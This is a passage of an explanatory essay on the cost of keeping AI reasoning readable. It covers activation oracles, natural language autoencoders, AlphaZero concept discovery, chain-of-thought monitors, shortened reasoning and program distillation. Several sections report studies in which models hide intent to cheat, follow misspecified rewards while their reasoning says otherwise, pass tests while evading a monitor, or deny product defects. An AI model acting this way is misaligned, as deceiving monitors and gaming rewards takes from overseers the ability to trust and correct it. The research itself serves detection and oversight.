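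Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case. A school problem has a handful of valid solutions, and changing a number in the question has an exact, predictable effect, but nobody can say exactly what should happen inside a transit model when the tunnel becomes slightly riskier. CODI and Coconut also keep their reasoning in six known places. A model that answers immediately has no designated reasoning steps, so an overseer would have to search every layer at every token, which is 100,000 vectors for a 1,000-token question and a 100-layer network.

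### Asking another model what the activations mean

A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in sentences. It began with LatentQA, the task of answering free-form questions about activations, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. They gave a model instructions in a system prompt, such as "act like a pirate", and saved its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. The correct answers came from the system prompt.

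Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data to build a general-purpose version. Their oracle, a copy of the model under study with some extra training, reads a question that begins with placeholder tokens. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to be explained, the program replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

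so that the added vector is as long as the original. The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It learned from about a million examples: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the place where the activations came from.

The main worry about such an oracle is text inversion. Activations contain a good deal of information about the text the model is reading, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. Given the activations from a transit question, an oracle could infer that the question is about tunnels and costs, and then generate its own argument. Its answer could be sensible and even correct without describing the transit model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this problem as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

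To rule it out, researchers test oracles on information that is in the model but not in the text. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then had them read only "My name is" and a name. The oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 14% of the time for models with publicly available weights, which got over 80% right when asked directly. In another test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

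The oracles extract some hidden information, but on both tests they are wrong much more often than they are right. They also tend to answer even without good grounds, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, the oracle doesn't show how it reached its answers. An overseer who uses one to understand an opaque model therefore has to trust a second opaque model.

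### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two copies of the model. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to produce h again. Training minimises

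L = 𝔼‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers measure success with the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / 𝔼‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Both copies first practise on summaries of text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is still missing from the reconstruction.

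This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, for instance by using the order of the bullet points to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

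They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations suggested that it planned to use "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and adjusted the other words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model ended its line to fit the new plan about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training data that explained the mistake.

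In a third case, the descriptions supplied part of the evidence. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers needed a separate method, which traces the causes of an output, to test this hypothesis, and the results supported it.

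The descriptions also contain invented details. For the rhyme, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about specific details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Statements about what the model was thinking may be just as unreliable, and readers can't check those against the text.

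The training objective helps explain why the descriptions contain invented details. Suppose an activation represents the fact that the second transit design is cheaper. A description that mentions two designs, a tunnel and a budget will distinguish this activation from activations in a cookery text, even if it includes the false claim that the first design is cheaper. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 40 conversations. A monitor compared the description of each activation with descriptions of eight others, and the right one won all 320 comparisons. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives that contained one, two or four false statements, where chance would be 50%. So a description can identify an activation almost perfectly but give little help in deciding which statements about it are true. If an official wants to know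 why the model rejected a design, one false statement could reverse the explanation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the method with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a weighted sum of learned directions. People or models then name each direction by looking at the texts where it is most active, and a name that fits those texts may not fit others. A natural language autoencoder produces English directly, but someone still has to verify that the English is accurate.

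Researchers are also developing tests for knowledge that a model can't or won't report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers from nine native-language backgrounds to test whether the autoencoder's descriptions reveal each writer's native language. The researchers also asked the model directly, in 32 different ways, to check whether the autoencoder reveals anything that a simple question would not.

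Natural language autoencoders have been most useful for finding single properties. Anthropic's researchers used them to look for signs that Claude recognised a test without mentioning it (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). These signs appeared on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the signs changed as expected, and found that making the test prompts more realistic reduced them.

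Uncovering a hidden motive is harder. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor using the autoencoder identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for an auditor using other interpretability tools.

Reading compiled reasoning this way adds back some of the computation that compilation removes. The autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. The compiled judge that Yu, Xu and colleagues trained gives its verdict in four tokens, compared with 2,118 for the slow process. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for each of the four tokens would take 1,200 tokens, more than half of what the slow process generated. Anthropic considers the method too computationally demanding to use on every token of a long transcript,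 so developers would have to choose which verdicts to examine.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes find out what a compiled model has learned even when the model doesn't describe it in words. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to show that AlphaZero's network, which learned from its own searches, represents concepts that human players use. But the probes could find only concepts that people had already labelled, and the study didn't cover sequences of moves.

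Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not yet have. They represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer and find it by solving

min ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept.

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small favours a direction that involves few activations. For a concept about a plan, the constraints use AlphaZero's search as well as its network. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, so it can't find concepts that don't. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though work on many other networks supports it.

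They then kept only the concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to help another program choose moves, which showed that it was learnable. It also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The researchers gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four got better at finding its moves in positions that involved the same concepts.

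In one example, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero finds them because it lacks people's habits about which ideas suit which positions.

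This is some of the best evidence that people can learn from what a network has compiled. But it took four of the strongest players in the world, who could work out the general idea from examples. Matching AlphaZero's moves doesn't prove that the players chose them for the same reasons. They also learned ideas that apply to many positions, not the full reasoning behind any one move. To study a single move, the researchers could still consult AlphaZero's search, which listed the replies it had considered to the queen's retreat.

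## What does it cost to keep the reasoning readable?

A developer doesn't have to choose between a full written record and none at all. A model can write fewer steps, write them only for hard questions, or write them when somebody asks. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) suggests a way to put these designs on one scale. If X is the question, Z the written reasoning and O the output, the conditional mutual information is

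I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a reader who knows only the transit question thinks the two designs are equally likely to win, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the verdict 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53. A model that answers at once has an empty Z and scores zero, so a monitor has nothing to gain from its reasoning. A score above zero is necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee it, because the monitor may not understand the text.

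### The monitorability tax

A model can do more computation on a question by having more weights, which increases the computation per token, or by writing more tokens. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how this choice affects monitoring. They trained a family of models whose initial training differed in computation by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that did equally well on standard tests.

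They scored monitorability on 13 evaluations with 24 environments, using a measure called g-mean². In its simplest form, this is the share of bad cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax, and also uses the term for a loss of ability. A developer willing to use the extra computation could instead let the larger model reason for longer, which would give slightly better answers that are harder to monitor.

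OpenAI marks the compute multipliers on a chart but doesn't give a general rate. An invented example shows how the tax arises. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each new token, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. A model with 20 billion weights that needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁴, or 60% more. Even if each of its passes took a quarter of the time, the user would wait twice as long. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, though OpenAI says waiting time may matter to some developers.

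The evidence for the trade-off is fairly thin. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. They also tested the models on the same kinds of problem as in training, so the loss in ability from keeping the reasoning readable could be larger or smaller on other work.

A developer can also have a model write out its reasoning only when somebody needs it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning it wrote in response. This improved monitoring, especially for models that had originally reasoned only briefly. Monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. But these models could still refer to their original reasoning,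 which an answer-only model doesn't have.

### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Developers often train models to write less, since shorter reasoning costs less. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2026) compares three ways to do this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The first cuts off responses at a fixed length and rewards the model only if what remains is correct. The second puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. The third rewards correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

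The researchers measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, the observer sees how a model diagnosed one patient and predicts its answer for a similar patient. If a_no is the observer's accuracy without the reasoning and a_cot its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

NSG = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no).

An observer that improves from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 30%. Other language models were the observers.

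| Model | Training method | Reduction in length | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings tested, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent, which no explanation could fix. On one set of diabetes records, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After training with a medium target length, it answered yes in 91% of runs for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. A developer could therefore read the shortened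 reasoning, find nothing obviously missing, and still predict the model's behaviour badly.

Monitors that looked for one particular influence did better. In one case, the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, and the monitor had to detect whether this had changed the answer. Its g-mean² fell by at most 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Shorter reasoning can still mention the user's views, because that takes only a sentence.

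Misleading hints in medical questions were harder to detect under the tightest length target, where the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. One question described a teenager with muscle rigidity and a fever after surgery and added that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine, though the right drug was dantrolene. The original Qwen3-8B model chose cyproheptadine and named the hint as its reason. The compressed version made the same choice but gave a clinical argument for it. Across all such cases where Qwen3-8B gave the hinted answer, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the hint in 6% before compression and 40% after.

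The drop depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length, so a developer can't tell from the token count alone whether the record is still adequate.

### Necessary steps can still omit a cause

Longer reasoning may not reveal every influence on an answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult diagnosis tasks and kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without writing out its reasoning. They then removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

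If the model is right in 50% of runs with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have contributed to at least

(50% − 40%) / 50% = 20%

of the correct answers in the first group. On one task, these lower bounds were 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical detail, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model can't have invented the reasoning to justify an answer it already had, because it couldn't reach the answer without the text.

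Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out the steps for one part of a task but process another influence in a single pass. It might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values but take age into account without writing anything. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the model needs many consecutive passes to process the influence itself, but this remains a hypothesis. In the transit example, a model could therefore write a long cost calculation that was necessary and accurate without ever mentioning a bias towards one contractor.

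### Rewards can separate the text from the behaviour

Grading the written reasoning to improve it can make it misleading. Lewis-Lim and colleagues recount that when Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and continue cheating. A badly designed reward for the output can also make the reasoning misleading, even if nobody grades the reasoning.

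In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured responses that exceeded it. In another, the model compared a response from Google's Gemini with one from Anthropic's Claude that people had rated equally, and earned more for favouring Gemini's. In the third, the model was told to write a correct program but was rewarded only if the program passed some of the tests and failed others. For comparison, Yan and Hewitt also trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

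Models trained with bad rewards followed those rewards instead of the instructions in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for the other models. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning caught only 18% of these cases. Models wrote about staying within the word limit, then produced up to three times that many words. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped when the reasoning contained a draft program it could check, but not on the comparison task, where the models rarely mentioned who had written each response.

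Yan and Hewitt then tried to get the models to write about what the reward really favoured, without telling them in advance what was wrong with it.

1. They trained a model as before and saved samples of its outputs with their rewards.
2. Another language model read samples with very different rewards and proposed descriptions of what earned a high reward. The researchers kept the description that most improved an untrained model's reward.
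3. They started training again from the original model, with the description in half of the prompts. The training updates left the description out of the prompt, so that the model would learn to mention the reward without it.

The monitor then caught 85% of the cases. The g-mean² for detecting them rose less, from 0.13 to 0.37, because false alarms also increased. On the comparison task, the monitor began flagging correctly trained models because their reasoning now mentioned scoring responses equally regardless of quality. The method also requires a second training run and an accurate description of the fault in the reward.

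### Training a model to write a more useful record

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a separate training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the output. For a question x, the model makes n attempts, each with reasoning zᵢ and an output oᵢ. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · { log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log[ (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ] },

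where π is the model's probability and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of three other attempts. The average is 0.275, so its own reasoning makes the output about 2.9 times as likely as the average does, and the attempt earns a positive reward. If the output is equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward is zero.

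A model could earn this reward by inventing a code in which harmless phrases stood for particular outputs. To discourage this, the researchers set a budget, ε, that limits how far the outputs following a given piece of reasoning can move from the original model's. They also cap the reward for the most informative attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

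The first experiment tested whether the new training stage could repair reasoning that had lost detail through compression. Training the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly lowered its score for coverage and legibility on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new stage then recovered some of that loss and kept most of the reduction in length.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
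|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

According to the researchers' summary, the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability across their three cases, but that overstates these figures. The result is still useful because it suggests a developer can keep much of the saving and get back part of the detail.

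The other two cases involved deliberate concealment. Anwar and colleagues had trained one small model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of runs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6% of runs, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those, with false alarms on 3.9% of the runs without cheating. Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

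The last model, a version of GPT-OSS-120B, had been given invented documents about hiding product defects from customers and about a monitor that would lead to its shutdown if its reasoning revealed that it was hiding them. It denied defects in 55.6% of relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After training, it denied defects in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

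Part of the improvement in both cases came from a change in behaviour that happened to be for the better. The objective doesn't favour honest outputs over dishonest ones, so developers can't rely on it to make a model honest. The training also makes some models write much more. On a set of ethical questions, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning grew from about 33 sentences to 61. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the gains last through further training or carry over to concealment that arises by accident.

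If a model ends its reasoning with its verdict, a reader can also predict the output perfectly without learning what caused it. In Yan and Hewitt's comparison task, the reasoning often ended with the scores the model was about to give, and an untrained model could copy them, but the monitor almost never detected the bias towards Gemini.

### Programs that people can rerun

Another way to keep a fast system readable is to compile the deliberation into code instead of weights. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a program for a task, runs it, studies the results and revises it. The finished program runs without the language model. The paper tests this method on 27 control problems, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making simulated robots walk. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the simple starting programs averaged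 0.204. PPO in the table is a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains a small neural network.

| Controller | Choice among listed actions | Continuous movements | Overall | Hours to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.733 | 0.603 | 0.656 | 5.1 |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.864 | 0.633 | 0.728 | 23.0 |
| Programs by GLM-5.3 | 0.864 | 0.618 | 0.718 | 38.0 |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.443 | 11.8 |

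The best programs clearly beat the PPO-trained network when the controller chose from a short list of actions, but only slightly when it had to set continuous forces. Weaker language models wrote programs that did worse than the network. The network had only one training run per task, of at most a million steps, so it might have done better with more training.

Finding the programs took a lot of computation. Claude Opus 5 tried 645 candidates across the 27 tasks, reading 86 million tokens and writing 1.9 million. But using a language model directly as the controller can take far more. GLM-5.3 kept the pole balanced for all 500 steps of one trial while writing 3.3 million tokens over 9.4 hours, or about 68 seconds per step. The same model wrote only slightly more, 4.1 million tokens, to build programs for all 27 tasks, though it also read 385 million. The finished programs need only an ordinary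 processor, and the ones Claude wrote completed the full set of tests in 96 seconds.

A program for balancing a pole might push right whenever the pole's angle plus half its speed of rotation is above zero. Unlike a chain of thought, this rule can't misrepresent how the system chooses its action, because the computer executes that very rule. Anyone can change the angle and rerun the program. Zheng and colleagues also banned imported modules and pretrained weights, so a program can't call a neural network.

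They describe the programs as interpretable but did not test whether people could follow them. A reader can see that the rule multiplies the speed by a half without knowing why a half works better than a third. Almost half of the revisions changed only numbers like these, and a program that controls the 17 joint forces of a simulated humanoid could contain many of them.

All 27 tasks also come with exact measurements and a score. A transit program could combine estimates of cost and ridership in a way that an official can inspect, but somebody would still have to produce the estimates. If a compiled language model produces them from the planning documents, the official can't inspect the judgment behind the program's inputs.

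### When is compilation worth it?

Whether to keep written reasoning depends on what it would help people catch. Let p be the share of answers that are harmful, d the extra chance of catching one by reading the reasoning as well as the answer, and K the cost of a harmful answer. If t is the extra cost of the readable system per query, f the share of queries that cause a false alarm and r the cost of reviewing one, the record pays for itself when

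p · d · K > t + f · r.

With the invented prices used earlier, a slow answer costs $0.099 more than a compiled one. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, reading the reasoning adds 30 percentage points to the chance of catching them, and 5% of queries raise false alarms that cost $1 each to review. Readable reasoning is then worth paying for when a harmful answer costs more than about $50. That justifies keeping it for transit designs, where a mistake costs far more than $50, but not for film recommendations.

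The number of queries doesn't appear in this formula because the costs and benefits both grow with it, but it does determine whether the developer can recover the one-off cost of compiling. A city that compares transit designs a few times a year would never recover that cost, so it may as well use the slow process. At 10,000 queries a day, the extra $0.099 per query adds up to about $361,000 a year, enough to pay for compilation and regular audits.

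Written reasoning is also less useful when people can check answers independently. Anyone with a calculator can verify a product without reading how the model multiplied, so d is close to zero. Software tests are less dependable, since a program can pass them and still be wrong. For a transit decision, the reasoning may be almost the only thing people can check at the time. But d can also be low because the reasoning is uninformative, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, so developers should measure d before deciding whether to keep a record.

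Models can't do some tasks without writing out their steps, so developers have little choice but to let them. Llama-2, for example, needs written steps for most school mathematics. As models need written steps for fewer tasks, more of the readable reasoning will exist only because a developer decided to spend compute on it.

These considerations lead to different designs for different jobs:

| Job | Stakes and checks | Reasonable design |
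|---|---|---|
| Sorting millions of customer emails | Low stakes; staff notice misdirected messages | Answer only, with random audits |
| Controlling a machine many times a second | A simulator can score each controller | A program |
| Long engineering calculations | High stakes; the model needs written steps | Written steps, with separate recalculation |
| Choosing a transit design | High stakes; no early check | The slow process, with a saved transcript |

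Developers can also combine designs by sending only unusual or high-stakes questions to the slow process, but a person or a model still has to recognise those questions.

### Who should pay for readable reasoning?

OpenAI gives the most direct argument for accepting the tax. It wrote in December 2025 that doing so may become necessary to deploy models safely as they improve and take on more consequential work. Korbak and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, want developers to consider monitorability when they train and release models. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak calls monitoring a fragile opportunity and argues for preserving it for as long as possible.

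Spending more to keep reasoning readable doesn't ensure that users can see it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers its customers the raw reasoning, a summary, or neither. OpenAI provides only summaries for its reasoning models. Google shows the reasoning in one of its web tools but sends only a signed code to software that connects to its models. A city official might therefore pay for thousands of reasoning tokens but have to rely on the company's own monitor to read them.

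A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable can lose customers to one whose models are cheaper, faster or more capable. Christiano raised the same worry about systems limited to actions that their overseers understand. Some of the harm from a bad answer may also fall on people outside the company, which would give the company less reason to keep the reasoning readable than the formula suggests.

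OpenAI's record shows how hard it may be to keep reasoning readable. The company released the less monitorable GPT-6 Astra less than a year after urging the industry to preserve monitorability, and reportedly attributed the decline partly to efforts to save computing power.

Another objection to legibility doesn't depend on competition. *limits to legibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the Go program AlphaGo as an example. Its tree search can easily be read as a sequence of board positions, but its neural network has no comparable line of reasoning to read. If expert judgment is mostly like the neural network, a developer could pay for a long written record that still leaves out much of what makes the answer good.

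A shared standard could weaken the competitive argument, because a company loses less by keeping its models' reasoning readable if its rivals do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers create standard tests of monitorability and publish their models' results. Customers could then compare models on readability as well as price, but the recommendation doesn't require any company to accept a slower or more expensive model.
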